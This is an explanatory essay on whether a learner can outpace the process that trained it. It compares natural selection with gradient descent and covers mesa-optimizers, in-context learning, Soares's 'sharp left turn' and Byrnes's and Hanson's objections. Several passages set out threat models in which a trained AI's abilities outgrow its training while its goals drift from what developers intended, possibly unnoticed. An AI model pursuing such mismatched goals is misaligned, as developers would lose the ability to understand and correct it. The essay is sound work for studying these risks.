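# Human learning, natural selection, and whether a trained AI can learn faster than the process that trained it

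## Two nested processes, an outer optimizer and the learner it produces

Writers compare human evolution with machine learning to argue about how capable a trained AI system can become relative to the procedure that trained it. Natural selection shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years. People then developed farming, writing, mathematics and spaceflight in roughly ten thousand years, far too short a time for selection to have added those abilities gene by gene. Some writers infer that a neural network could likewise learn faster than its training procedure. Others reply that we can learn little from the human case, because training differs so much from natural selection in its speed and in how directly it shapes what the system thinks.

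Both camps describe two processes, one of which produces the other. The *outer optimizer* shapes a learner from outside by keeping changes that score well. For brains this is natural selection, and for neural networks it is gradient descent. An *inner learner* is a system produced by such a process that itself learns while it runs. Each change the outer optimizer makes is an *outer update*, and each change of state by which the inner learner learns is an *inner step*. For finches, a new generation is an outer update, and a bird remembering where it found seeds yesterday is an inner step.

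### Natural selection

Natural selection occurs when individuals vary in a heritable trait that is linked to how many descendants they leave. The population average then shifts toward the trait values that left more descendants. Stratton (2008), in *Case Studies in Evolutionary Ecology*, describes the ground finches of a small Galápagos island during the drought of 1977. The drought left mostly large, hard seeds, which birds with small beaks could not easily crack. Of the 186 birds with beaks 8.0 to 8.9 mm deep, 10 survived, compared with 43 of the 186 with beaks 10.0 to 10.9 mm deep. The average beak depth was 9.31 mm before the drought and 9.84 mm among the survivors.

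Offspring inherit only part of such a difference. Measurements of parents and chicks gave a heritable share of 0.78. The breeder's equation, R = h²S, multiplies that share (h²) by the survivors' difference (S) to predict the change in the next generation's average (R). Here 0.78 × 0.53 gives 0.41 mm, so the predicted average was 9.72 mm, and the actual average was 9.70 mm.

This process changed the mix of birds without enlarging any individual bird's beak. Selection on a single gene works the same way. *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (Cook, Grant and colleagues, 2012) analysed an experiment near Cambridge in which dark moths survived each day at about 91 percent of the rate of pale ones, because birds spotted them more easily on clean bark. The dark form's share of the local population fell from 12 percent in 2001 to 1 percent in 2007, though no dark moth turned pale. Selection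 also has no fixed endpoint. After heavy rain in 1983 brought back small, soft seeds, the finches' average beak size fell, and *Fluctuating selection* reports that within a few years it had more or less returned to where it started.

### Gradient descent

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training begins with a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. The *gradient* lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

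A network with one weight shows the arithmetic. Suppose it predicts y as w times x, the training example is x = 2 and y = 6, and w starts at 1. The prediction is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of that error with respect to w is 2x(wx − y) = −16, so raising w slightly will reduce the error. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8, and the error drops to 5.76. A second step raises the weight to 2.28, and further steps bring it closer to 3, where the error is zero. Real training adjusts many weights at once. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights.

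Is it more than a figure of speech to call both of these processes optimizers? Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, gives a precise sense in which it is. He writes one update rule for both:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ is the trait or weight, f is the slope of performance, M sets how far a given slope moves θ, b covers changes that do not come directly from that slope, and ξ is noise. In the one-weight network, f is 16, M is 0.05, and the other terms are zero. For the finches, f is the slope of survival against beak depth and M is the variance in beak depth. Their product is the 0.53 mm increase from survival alone, and b is about −0.14 mm, the part of that increase lost through imperfect inheritance.

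Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, makes a related point about a standard equation of quantitative genetics, Lande's equation, which he calls "literally gradient ascent". In it, average traits climb the slope of log mean fitness at a rate that heritable variation sets. (With one trait, it reduces to the breeder's equation.)

The similarity is real but limited. Frank presents the rule as a way of partitioning change, not as an empirical hypothesis, and Grimmer objects that it can classify an algorithm's parts without identifying which biological mechanism would carry them out. Nor can the rule determine how fast either process runs. The two processes also obtain the slope in very different ways in practice. Selection estimates it through the survival and death of variants in a population, while gradient descent calculates it for a single set of weights.

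### Two ways of training a language model

*Pretraining* teaches a network to predict text. At each point in a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The higher the probability it gave the actual next token, the smaller the loss. If the passage is "the capital of France is Paris" and the network gave "Paris" a probability of one fifth, the loss at that point is about 2.3 bits; if it gave one half, the loss is 1 bit. Nobody has to label anything, because the text already contains the right answer for each prediction. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021).

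In *reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers*, the model writes a whole solution to a mathematics problem or a programming task, and a checker compares the final answer with a key or runs the program against tests. If two of eight attempts succeed, the update makes the tokens in those two more probable and the tokens in the other six less probable. The score covers a whole attempt, which may run to thousands of tokens, and does not show which steps helped. The model can, however, find solutions that no human wrote down for it. The procedure resembles natural selection in that it must produce variants and see which do well, but each update adjusts the weights of one network using a gradient.

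Developers run such phases in a pipeline. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as purely sequential, with each phase starting from the weights the previous one produced. *Deployment* begins when the last phase ends. People then use the model, and its weights ordinarily no longer change.

### How a network with fixed weights can still learn

A network with fixed weights can still change its behaviour in response to its input. As it reads a prompt, it computes intermediate values called *activations*, which differ from prompt to prompt even though the weights stay the same. If a prompt pairs "blick" with "blickodo" and "tarn" with "tarnodo", then gives "mesp" alone, a capable language model will continue with "mespodo" without any change to its weights. Improvement from material in the input is called *in-context learning*.

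Brown and colleagues described in-context learning as an inner loop inside the outer loop of pretraining. They gave GPT-3 the same tests with no worked examples, with one, and with a few (typically 10 to 100). Its accuracy on the trivia quiz TriviaQA was 64.3 percent with no examples, 68.0 percent with one, and 71.2 percent with a few. *When Context Sticks* (2026) still uses nearly the same two-loop picture, but the survey of agentic models treats the pretrained model as the inner loop and places the prompt's examples in the outer one.

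It is debatable whether this counts as learning. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes in-context learning as activating knowledge from pretraining, while Brown and colleagues deliberately chose terms that also allow for the model learning something new. The trivia result fits the textbook's view fairly well, since the sample questions do not contain the answers to later ones and presumably help the model recognise the type of quiz. A better test would require the model to learn a rule that the training data could not have supplied.

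Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) built one. They placed unrelated everyday words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a square grid, took a random walk over it, and gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, only the sequence of words visited. The model had to continue with a word adjacent to the last one. Once the context passed a certain length, accuracy rose quickly, in a pattern that simple copying of neighbours already seen could not explain. The model's internal representations changed too. When the researchers averaged the representations of each word and plotted the averages in two dimensions, the points formed the grid. In a version with the words arranged in a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, consistent with their ordinary meanings, but on opposite sides in a late layer, consistent with their positions in the ring.

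The model still retained what it had learned in pretraining, however. When Park and colleagues scrambled the order of the days of the week, the familiar weekly cycle still dominated the representations and the new order appeared only in weaker components, although with enough context the model did answer by the new order. So the model was doing more than looking up an old task, at least for small artificial structures, but this does not show that a network can learn a whole science this way.

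Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, gave a further reason to take the effect seriously as learning. They showed that, for the kind of network layer they analysed, adding a prompt has mathematically the same result as slightly changing the weights. The stored weights don't actually change, and a fresh prompt starts from them again.

A brain stores what it learns differently. Experience strengthens some synapses, the connections between neurons, and weakens others, while the inherited genome stays the same. Synapses are the closest thing a brain has to weights, so learning within a lifetime changes the structure that stays fixed in a deployed network. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* emphasizes this contrast. A person working on a hard question for ten minutes learns things in the first five that are essential to the next five,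 and the essay denies that GPT-3 works like that. This is right about weights but too strong about activations, given what Park and colleagues saw, and today's models also write long chains of reasoning in which later steps build on earlier ones. The brain and the network are both inner learners, but they differ in where the learning is stored and how long it lasts.

### Optimized systems, learning systems and searching systems

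*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. This definition is meant to prevent a confusion, since the phrase "inner optimizer" can suggest that anything an optimizer produces must have goals of its own. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none. Whether something is an optimizer therefore depends on how it works inside and cannot be determined from its behaviour alone.

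Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network that is an optimizer in this sense a *mesa-optimizer* (from a Greek word for "below"), and they call the training procedure that produced it the base optimizer. When it is unclear whether a trained network searches, they call it only a "learned algorithm". A network can be an inner learner without being a mesa-optimizer, or a mesa-optimizer that learns nothing while it runs.

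Four cases show how the properties come apart.

| System | Did an optimizer shape it? | Does it learn while it runs? | Does it search for ways to reach a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, its designers | No | No |
| Image classifier after training | Yes, gradient descent | No | In general, no |
| In-context learner | Yes, gradient descent | Yes, in its activations | Not necessarily |
| Chess program that plans ahead | Yes, its programmers and often training | Not necessarily | Yes |

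The thermostat is the case most likely to mislead, because it is not an optimizer but looks as if it has a goal. It acts whenever the room departs from a target temperature, but it does this by comparing temperatures and flipping a switch, without weighing one plan against another. The chess program is an optimizer because it searches through thousands of plans for one that wins, even though it may be no more skilled after a hundred games than before the first. If programmers wrote that search by hand, the program is not a mesa-optimizer, since training did not produce the search.

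The in-context learner is harder to classify. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) calls in-context learning in general "mesa-optimization", which is looser than the original definition. The looser use has some justification. If a network finds a rule by testing candidate rules on the examples in its prompt and keeping the one that fits best, it is running a search, and Park and colleagues interpret their own results as evidence of some implicit optimization. But the objective of that search would be to fit the examples, not to bring about a preferred state of the world.

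Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to explain why an outer optimizer might produce a system that does its own searching. In the model, the outer optimizer has P bits of optimization to divide among N situations, each of which needs its own policy. If it uses them all on ready-made responses, each situation gets P/N bits. It can instead use f(x) bits to build a system that does x bits of searching in each situation, and divide the remaining bits among the situations as before. The total per situation is then (P − f(x))/N + x.

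Suppose P = 1,000 and each bit of inner search takes 50 bits to build. Putting all 1,000 bits into search then gives 20 bits in every situation. Ready-made responses give 100 bits each if there are 10 situations, but only 10 bits each if there are 100. Under these assumptions, search is better once there are more than 50 situations, the same as the number of bits needed to build one bit of search. The paper describes the model as greatly simplified, but it explains why varied surroundings should favour systems that work things out on the spot, and much the same reasoning applies to systems that learn on the spot.

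In their biological example, plants mostly rely on responses that selection fixed in advance, whereas human brains search for actions, including ones that never arose during selection. They treat evolution as the base optimizer and brains as mesa-optimizers, but add in a footnote that they do not expect the analogy to survive "intense scrutiny". The analogy is strained because nothing in a population of finches explicitly represents fitness, so natural selection is an optimizer only in a looser sense than the one they require of a mesa-optimizer.

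A system can learn fast without pursuing a goal. For example, a network can learn an arbitrary map from a few pages of text and use it only to predict the next word. Systems might also pursue goals without visible search, since Hubinger and colleagues leave open whether search is necessary for pursuing a coherent objective. Fast learning and goal pursuit are easy to confuse because the human brain does both, and we cannot tell from the history of human achievement alone how much each contributed.

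## The argument from human learning, premise by premise

The few worked examples in a GPT-3 prompt look minor next to the model's 300 billion tokens of pretraining. This might suggest that whatever a network learns while it runs is a small adjustment to what training gave it, and that a trained network therefore could not pursue goals with much power of its own. Hubinger and colleagues had a reason to expect something like this in 2019, because developers of most models then used vastly more computation on training than on running them. It therefore seemed best for training to do most of the optimization and leave behind a network of finely tuned rules of thumb. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, also thinks that learning within a context window (the text a model can take in at once) is far more limited than learning that changes the weights.

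The argument from human learning is a reply to that conclusion. Animal brains took hundreds of millions of years to evolve and a person has only decades in which to learn, so by the same reasoning human learning should have been a small adjustment to what selection supplied, yet people reached the Moon. Writers usually raise the argument because they worry about goals. Selection favoured traits that left more descendants, but people use contraception. A similar mismatch in an AI system would be more dangerous if the system's abilities could grow far beyond what its training produced.

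The argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection is an outer optimizer, and it produced human brains.
2. Human learning gains abilities far faster than natural selection does.
3. So a learner can be more powerful than the process that made it.
4. Gradient descent on large networks resembles natural selection in the relevant way.

If these premises hold, a network trained by gradient descent could also be a more powerful learner than the procedure that trained it.

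### How well the premises hold up

For this argument, natural selection only has to be an outer optimizer in the loose sense that it shaped brains by keeping what worked.

The claim about speed goes back at least to *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI. He described an optimization process as one that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. Jumbling the parts of a car at random will almost never produce a vehicle, so anything that reliably produces vehicles is an optimization process. He distinguished the *object level*, the things an optimizer produces, from the *meta level*, the process that produces them. A cat is at the object level, while the mutation, recombination and selection that produced it are at the meta level and are far simpler than a cat.

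Cats learn too, but what a cat has learned is lost when it dies. Bees build hives and beavers build dams without having worked out how, and neither can learn to build what the other builds. So in Yudkowsky's account, brains did little of the optimizing on Earth for most of the history of life. This changed when humans began making a very wide range of things and passing on their skills through language and writing. He wrote that natural selection takes hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

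The claim that selection needs "hundreds of generations to do anything" is too strong, since the Galápagos finches' beaks deepened by about 0.4 mm in one generation. But cracking hard seeds is a fairer test for comparing selection with human learning than building rockets, because animals were never selected for building rockets. A person left with only hard seeds would still solve the problem faster than selection did, by picking up a stone to crack them.

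It is less clear whose learning the premise describes. One person can learn to crack nuts or drive a car, but nobody has worked out spaceflight alone, and Yudkowsky credits language and writing for such achievements. Quintin Pope, a critic of the argument, replies that this sharing of knowledge is what set humans apart and that language models already benefit from it. For now, the premise seems true of individuals for skills like driving and of humanity as a whole for achievements like spaceflight.

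A simple process that runs for long enough can build something much better than itself at the same kind of work. Yudkowsky's explanation is that selection began by accident and has hardly been improved since, whereas brains are "optimized optimizers", the product of millions of years of selection. If selection also gets credit for rockets because it built the engineers, then nothing can surpass its maker by definition, and the rule can't be used to predict how fast the product will learn. Predicting that trained networks will be weak requires a version of the rule that could turn out false, and humans are a counterexample to that version.

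Most of the disagreement concerns the resemblance between natural selection and gradient descent. The resemblance that matters here is fairly narrow. Both processes keep whatever scores well, and a system that learns for itself can score well. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), which Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that he would expect the same pattern from outer loops like natural selection and gradient descent. Gradient descent clearly produces systems that learn in context, but the systems produced by the two processes could differ a great deal in how well they learn.

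Hubinger and colleagues point to one such difference, which they call an information funnel. Selection acts on DNA, which builds the brain only indirectly, whereas gradient descent sets the individual weights of a network. The funnel favours compact designs, and a general method is more compact than a long list of responses. For example, a method for solving any maze can be described more briefly than every turn in a single long, complicated one, so a training process that favours short programs might arrive at the general method after seeing just one maze. Gradient descent lacks the funnel, so there is one less reason to expect it to produce a strong inner learner, although other pressures, such as penalties on the size of the weights, also push it towards simplicity. Byrnes makes the more basic objection that a human lifetime corresponds to the training run itself, not to what the network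 does afterwards.

There is also some doubt about what kind of learner gradient descent produces. Several studies had linked in-context learning to gradient descent, suggesting that the trained network runs a small training procedure of its own. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) questioned whether this holds for real language models, because the supporting experiments used weights constructed by hand or networks trained explicitly to learn in context. This criticism doesn't undermine the argument from human learning, which requires the network to learn but not to use gradient descent to do it. Brains, too, presumably learn without running natural selection.

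### Four meanings of "outpace"

Whether a learner has outpaced its maker depends on what we measure. There are at least four candidates:

- *Speed* is the ability gained per unit of time.
- *Data efficiency* is how little data the learner needs for each new skill.
- *Final performance* is how good the learner eventually becomes.
- *Total contribution* is how much of the information in the finished system came from its own learning and how much from its maker.

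A chess program written entirely by hand can beat its programmer, but it never improves, however many games it plays. DeepMind's AlphaZero instead became strong by playing against itself. Byrnes explains that a built-in simulator with a checkmate detector gave it unlimited perfect feedback. A person learning to drive is a different case, because natural selection produced the learner.

| Does it outpace its maker? | Speed | Data efficiency | Final performance | Total contribution |
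|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written chess program and its programmer | No, it never improves | No, it learns nothing from games | Yes | No, the programmer supplied everything |
| AlphaZero and its programmers | Yes, it needed hours, not years | No, it needed millions of games | Yes | Yes for knowledge of chess, no for the method of learning |
| Learner driver and natural selection | Yes | Yes, dozens of hours of practice are enough | Yes, in a car that other people built | Almost certainly not |

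The hand-written program wins without learning anything, so a product can beat its maker without being a fast learner. Learning fast can also mean either taking little time or needing little data, and AlphaZero is fast only in the first sense. A computer can get through a year's worth of human practice in minutes, but AlphaZero needed millions of games, more than any person could play in a lifetime.

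Learning to drive is the most useful case for the argument. Natural selection has had no time to adapt people to cars, and it can remove a dangerous habit only when the animals that have it leave fewer offspring, whereas a learner driver can correct one after a single near miss. But before the first lesson, the learner can already judge distances, control both hands and guess where a pedestrian is about to step. Those abilities came from evolution and years of childhood, and the lessons would be useless without them and add only a small part of what goes into driving.

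So the driver's own learning is a small share of the total but still very powerful. In-context learning may well contribute little in total compared with training, but as the human case shows, it doesn't follow that the learning is slow or the resulting ability weak.

Yudkowsky's essay fits this reading better than one might expect. He thought that writing and science had transformed history but did not rival the brain in complexity, and that people overlook the brain's share of the work because it runs in the background. To illustrate this, he suggested trying to tell chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment. On his account, humans are faster than selection, even though selection may have contributed more to the total. He did not measure either contribution in bits.

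Speed is hard to measure too. In a follow-up, Yudkowsky said he would judge the speed of selection by how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change, rather than by population size. His example is a wolf that uses 10 percent more energy each day and hunts 20 percent better. With a fixed supply of rabbits, such wolves could replace the old kind while the total number of wolves falls. Human inventions such as better weapons can also spread while the population falls, so growth in population or output is at best an indirect measure of how fast people learn.

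The toy model of Hubinger and colleagues gives another reason not to read much into smallness. In the earlier example, training used 1,000 bits to build a system that could do only 20 bits of searching in any one situation. But the system's total searching exceeds 1,000 bits once it has met more than 50 situations, and after 100 it reaches 2,000 bits, twice what training used. The system is still no stronger in any one situation, because each search starts afresh and the computing power available at run time limits how far it can go.

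The paper does not claim that a mesa-optimizer is more powerful than its base optimizer. It says that humans massively outperform other species, especially in new environments, and that human behaviour such as building computers is completely novel from the perspective of evolution. The first claim compares products of selection with each other and the second is about novelty, so neither ranks humans against selection itself. The paper's remark about computation also describes the models of 2019. Models that write long chains of reasoning now do much more of their work at run time, so it is less certain that training will do nearly all the optimizing.

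### Possible, probable and sudden

People draw conclusions of quite different strength from the human case:

- An inner learner *can* outpace its outer optimizer.
- An inner learner produced by large-scale training *probably will*.
- It will do so *suddenly*.

The human case alone shows only that a learner can learn faster than the process that made it. One example is enough to refute the rule that none can. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution in roughly this way, calling it an evocative analogy and "to some extent, an existence proof". Byrnes also accepts it as an existence proof, although he thinks evolution differs too much from AI training for us to draw detailed lessons from it. Strictly speaking, the proof covers only brains. Networks with fixed weights might face a limit that brains do not, and we can't determine from the human case whether they do.

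The human case alone does not tell us how often a learner will outpace the process that produced it. If anything, other animals count against the claim that this is probable. Selection has produced many animals that learn, and on Yudkowsky's account it remained far ahead of cats, bees and beavers. Humans are also not a random sample of these animals, since only a species that had already outpaced selection could be writing about the question.

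An argument that an inner learner will probably outpace its training needs reasons that come from the training itself. One such reason is that working things out on the spot is an advantage in varied surroundings. But Hubinger and colleagues add a condition they call reachability. Gradient descent moves by small steps, each of which must usually improve the score, and a sophisticated inner optimizer may bring no benefit until much of it is in place. Training could then miss such an optimizer even if it would have scored very well. Larger networks probably help, because they can contain more kinds of algorithm. Memory would help too, although in 2019 they called a network that stored what it learned from one episode to the next "completely hypothetical".

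Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, offers a more direct reason. He argues that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately because those lessons share a simple logical structure, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie countless facts about apples. He pictures general ability as a well that systems slide into if training pushes them far enough, and thinks this is how natural selection produced general intelligence without foresight. If he is right, an inner learner that outpaces its training becomes probable, but the support then comes from a theory about the structure of good reasoning, which the human case illustrates but does little to confirm. One reader asked in the comments whether raising a child would count as another "real example of intelligence being developed". It is a good question, because a child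 becomes capable over many years and mostly under supervision.

Soares also claims that the change will be sudden, and he calls it the *sharp left turn*. He predicts that at some point an AI system will start to work well in domains far beyond its training, but its *alignment*, the match between what it pursues and what its developers intended, will not carry over. Such a system could master physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without explicit training for the tasks it does best. He notes that humans landed on the Moon without first needing generations of selection for better rocket engineers. When people object that some other actor would have an AI nearly as good, he replies that humans with machines made a sharp break from what all other animals had achieved in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity.

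Those breaks are real, but they came long after the brain that made them possible. Byrnes says that humans with basically modern anatomy and intelligence lived in Africa 100,000 years ago. For nearly all of the time since then, birds were the fastest and highest flyers on Earth. The human record therefore shows a very long delay, followed by a rise that looks abrupt on the timescale of evolution. It does not show that a learner outpaces an outer optimizer as soon as that optimizer has produced it, and there is no obvious way to convert the delay or the rise into the timescale of a training run.

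Soares lists three replies he often hears, without arguing against them there. Some people say that selection was not a very intelligent optimizer, which is an objection to the comparison with AI development. Elsewhere in the post, he grants that humans, unlike selection, can foresee problems and adjust their training. Others doubt that humans rose so sharply above the evolutionary trend, which bears directly on whether the change was sudden. Still others credit the invention of culture and think that nothing within our existing culture could make a similar leap past us. Soares also concedes that his prediction is awkward to test, because he expects that we have already seen most of the advance evidence.

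A sudden jump is easier to imagine if the AI can redesign itself. Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 essay that natural selection and the human brain had both stayed almost unchanged while their products improved, whereas an AI able to rewrite its own code would change the process that produces the improvements. He did not discuss networks trained by gradient descent in the essay, and he called its reasoning "mere analogic reasoning", good for qualitative predictions at best. Soares says that his left turn does not require self-rewriting, since people cannot rewrite their own brains and still far outstrip other animals. He therefore reuses Yudkowsky's comparison of speeds but needs a separate argument for why the jump would be sudden.

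The economist Robin Hanson tried to test the earlier argument against history in *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism* (2008). He took Yudkowsky to imply that growth should have jumped most when natural selection began and when human culture appeared, and by less with cells, sex, writing and science. Hanson found little support for this in the fossil record, where perhaps two of five dramatic events between 3.8 and 0.6 billion years ago belonged to the lesser group and none to the greater. The arrival of humans did not stand out in the more recent record either, since the start of farming and the start of industry seemed to have changed growth rates by similar amounts. Hanson also doubted that writing had caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did not help farmers much. He concluded that an AI might be able to change how it thinks without having the wisdom to make useful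 changes.

Yudkowsky answered that he had not meant to predict jumps in growth. He thinks changes to the optimizing process itself are rare and that most of the historical record reflects one invention opening the way to others, which can produce exponential acceleration without any such change. This is a fair defence of his account of the past, but it weakens the account as a basis for forecasts. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a change to the optimizing process to cause a speedup in the future if such changes had no visible relation to past speedups. Hanson's evidence doesn't weaken the comparison between human learning and selection, because growth rates can change by similar amounts at each transition while people still learn far faster than selection works. But it does make it hard to infer a sudden jump from that comparison.

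Byrnes accepts most of the argument. He thinks future AI systems will be able to generate ideas, judge them and build on the good ones without human help, and that this could take them arbitrarily far beyond existing human knowledge. But he would bet that the transition will be more gradual than a single training run, taking perhaps a couple of years.

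## Which part of AI development corresponds to evolution

Byrnes objects that a human lifetime corresponds to the training run, which changes what the argument from human learning predicts. In that argument, gradient descent corresponds to natural selection and the running network to a person. Byrnes instead compares the engineers to natural selection and gradient descent to a person's learning.

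| In biology | *Training as evolution* | *Engineering as evolution* |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers and their design searches |
| The genome | The trained weights | The code for training and running the network |
| Learning within a lifetime | In-context learning | Gradient descent |
| An adult | The network partway through a long input | The trained network |

If training is like evolution, the fast learner to worry about is something inside the network that keeps learning after training ends. Nobody wrote its learning method, and the network's developers might not notice how good it had become. If engineering is like evolution, the fast learner is gradient descent, which does outpace the process that produced it. Researchers spent decades working out today's training methods, and a single run gives a network more knowledge than any programmer could type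 in. But this has been going on for years, and developers start each run, watch the loss fall and can stop whenever they like.

Developers can watch a training run and still not understand it. The loss measures how well a network predicts text, not what it will do with its knowledge, and Byrnes does not claim that people will be able to read a trained system's thinking. A jump in ability could also still come from a different source. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he imagines someone starting a new run from random weights with a better learning algorithm, in which case the developers would at least know that they had changed something.

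### Byrnes's case for engineers

Byrnes set out his case in 2021 in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as a person across a wide range of tasks. He defines the evolution analogy by three ingredients:

- *Outer and inner*: people write and run an outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, which searches automatically for an inner algorithm.
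- *Outer as lead designer*: the search does most of the real design work, and people may have no idea how the result manages to learn.
- *Inner as AGI*: the inner algorithm can work without the outer one. People can answer a hard question without waiting for evolution to produce cleverer descendants.

He claims only that nobody will build AGI with all three present, and he accepts that any two could be. If engineers write a learning algorithm and let a search choose the number of layers, the search does not do most of the design. If a system has to keep updating its weights to answer a hard question, the outer algorithm is part of the AGI.

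His preferred comparison, "genome = code", uses the example of a program that learns to play Pac-Man. The genome corresponds to the code for training and running the player, learning within a lifetime to training, and an adult's thoughts and actions to the trained player. The 2021 version of his table had no row for evolution because engineers, rather than evolution, designed the code. A later version adds a small row for automated searches over a handful of settings that people can read and understand.

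Byrnes cites the history of engineering as a reason to expect engineers to keep that job. People who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied wings and aerodynamics and tinkered, rather than running many generations of automated search over body plans. One commenter replied that machine learning is unlike other engineering because it already relies on enormous automated searches, and Byrnes conceded that arguments of this kind "only go so far".

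He puts more weight on which algorithms suit automated design. He thinks they are the ones that need little computing power to run and are extremely complicated. An image classifier fits because a computer can run it thousands of times a second, so a search can try it over and over, and because it has to contain details, such as the shapes and colours of trucks, that nobody could write out by hand. A learning algorithm fits poorly because one run may occupy a supercomputer for weeks and its principles are simple, for example that something seen before is likely to turn up again. He therefore thinks people should write the learning algorithm and use it to produce the classifier.

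Byrnes then considers how a search might produce an AGI anyway. If each candidate started from nothing, it would have to build up an understanding of the world before anyone could score it. Byrnes guesses that this would take at least weeks or months, and he doubts that programmers would wait that long for each small change a search made. They would instead inspect each result, form a hypothesis and rewrite the code, which is ordinary engineering. They could save time by carrying knowledge over from one version to the next, but only if they had designed the format that stores it, so they would still be doing much of the design.

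The remaining possibility is a search that produces both a knowledgeable system and its ability to keep learning. Byrnes calls this probably the weakest link in this part of his argument, but he sees two obstacles. First, if training rewards a network for answering questions about a biology textbook in its input, it may fill the network with biology without teaching it to learn from books, because knowing more biology beforehand always makes the task easier. Second, developers would have to solve the same hard problem twice, because gradient descent builds up knowledge in the weights and the network would need another way to build it up in its activations. He expects developers to keep gradient descent running instead.

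The textbook problem looks easier to avoid than he suggests. Developers could train on newly invented material each time, like the random word grids Park and colleagues used, where prior knowledge of the facts doesn't help.

Byrnes also expected that a learning algorithm found by search inside a network would run slowly. To sort a list, for example, it would have to rely mostly on multiplying matrices, whereas a programmer can write ordinary code that suits the chip. Neither Byrnes nor a commenter who disagreed with him measured the penalty, but he thought it could reach many orders of magnitude, and the commenter expected much less than a factor of ten for almost any algorithm that people care about.

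### Learning rules that a search discovered

In 2021, Byrnes wrote that people had directly invented every learning algorithm his readers had heard of. A commenter cited an evolutionary search by Co-Reyes and colleagues that had arrived at temporal-difference learning, a standard method that corrects each forecast of future reward using the forecast made one step later. Byrnes replied that the search had chosen only a loss function, while people had written the thousands of lines of code around it. He calculated that the loss function contained at most 104 bits of information, the same as the word "reinforcement" in plain text. Co-Reyes and colleagues had also deliberately made their search space broad enough to include known methods.

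*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) had already provided a better counterexample. It used a search to produce a learning rule from toy environments alone. The rule then worked on Atari video games, though the paper claimed only "non-trivial performance" on them. Byrnes had allowed for such exceptions, adding that as far as he knew none had led to state-of-the-art results.

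A Google DeepMind team (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) used an automated search to produce DiscoRL, a reinforcement-learning rule. They report that it beats or competes with the best existing methods on several difficult benchmarks.

An agent that learns by reinforcement has a policy, which chooses its actions, and usually makes predictions, such as how much reward an action will bring. Designers normally write equations for how experience should change both. DiscoRL agents also make predictions to which nobody has assigned a meaning, and a second neural network, the *meta-network*, replaces the equations. It reads the agent's actions, rewards and predictions and produces targets for the agent to move towards. The search works as follows:

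1. The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first it teaches the agents nothing useful.
2. Many agents learn at the same time, each in its own environment, all using the same meta-network.
3. The program estimates how well the agents are doing and calculates how a small change to each weight of the meta-network would have affected this. It does so by tracing the effect through the agents' own updates. The result is called the *meta-gradient*.
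4. The program adjusts the meta-network to improve the agents' performance, and the process repeats.

Afterwards, the researchers froze the meta-network and used it to train new agents from scratch. The first search used 57 Atari games and produced a rule called Disco57. They tested it on ProcGen (games with randomly generated levels) and DMLab-30 (a set of three-dimensional tasks), then added both sets to the search to produce Disco103. Finally, they tested both rules on three games that had not been used in either search: Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a dungeon game) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes).

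The discovered rules performed well in unfamiliar games with very different observations and actions, and when used to train agents much larger than those in the search. Increasing the number and variety of games in the search produced better rules. Some predictions without an assigned meaning came to track useful things, such as whether a large reward was coming.

The search required a lot of computation. Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that discovering Disco103 used 2,048 cores of Google's specialised chips for 60 hours. Discovering Disco57 took about 600 million steps of play in each game, or roughly 34 billion in total.

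Gaspard's tests suggest that Disco103 is not the best rule for every task. DQN, an older hand-designed algorithm, had a higher average score on four of the six tasks, and Disco103 had a higher one on the other two. In Breakout, DQN averaged 9.2 and Disco103 averaged 1.6, while in Qbert, DQN averaged 409 and Disco103 averaged 874. But his agents were small and had only 4 million steps of practice, compared with 200 million in the original Atari tests, so the results are weak evidence of how the rule performs at full scale.

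The amount of practice also mattered when several agents learned together in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026). In a navigation task, Disco103 did worse than a hand-designed method after about 131,000 steps but better after about a million. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes a severe lack of comparisons between ways of searching for such algorithms, so it is too early to treat DiscoRL's method as the best available.

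DiscoRL still undermines Byrnes's appeal to the historical record. It also weakens one of his reasons, which was that a search over learning algorithms would get very little information because each trial takes so long. DiscoRL's meta-gradient supplies a correction for every weight of the meta-network while the agents are still learning.

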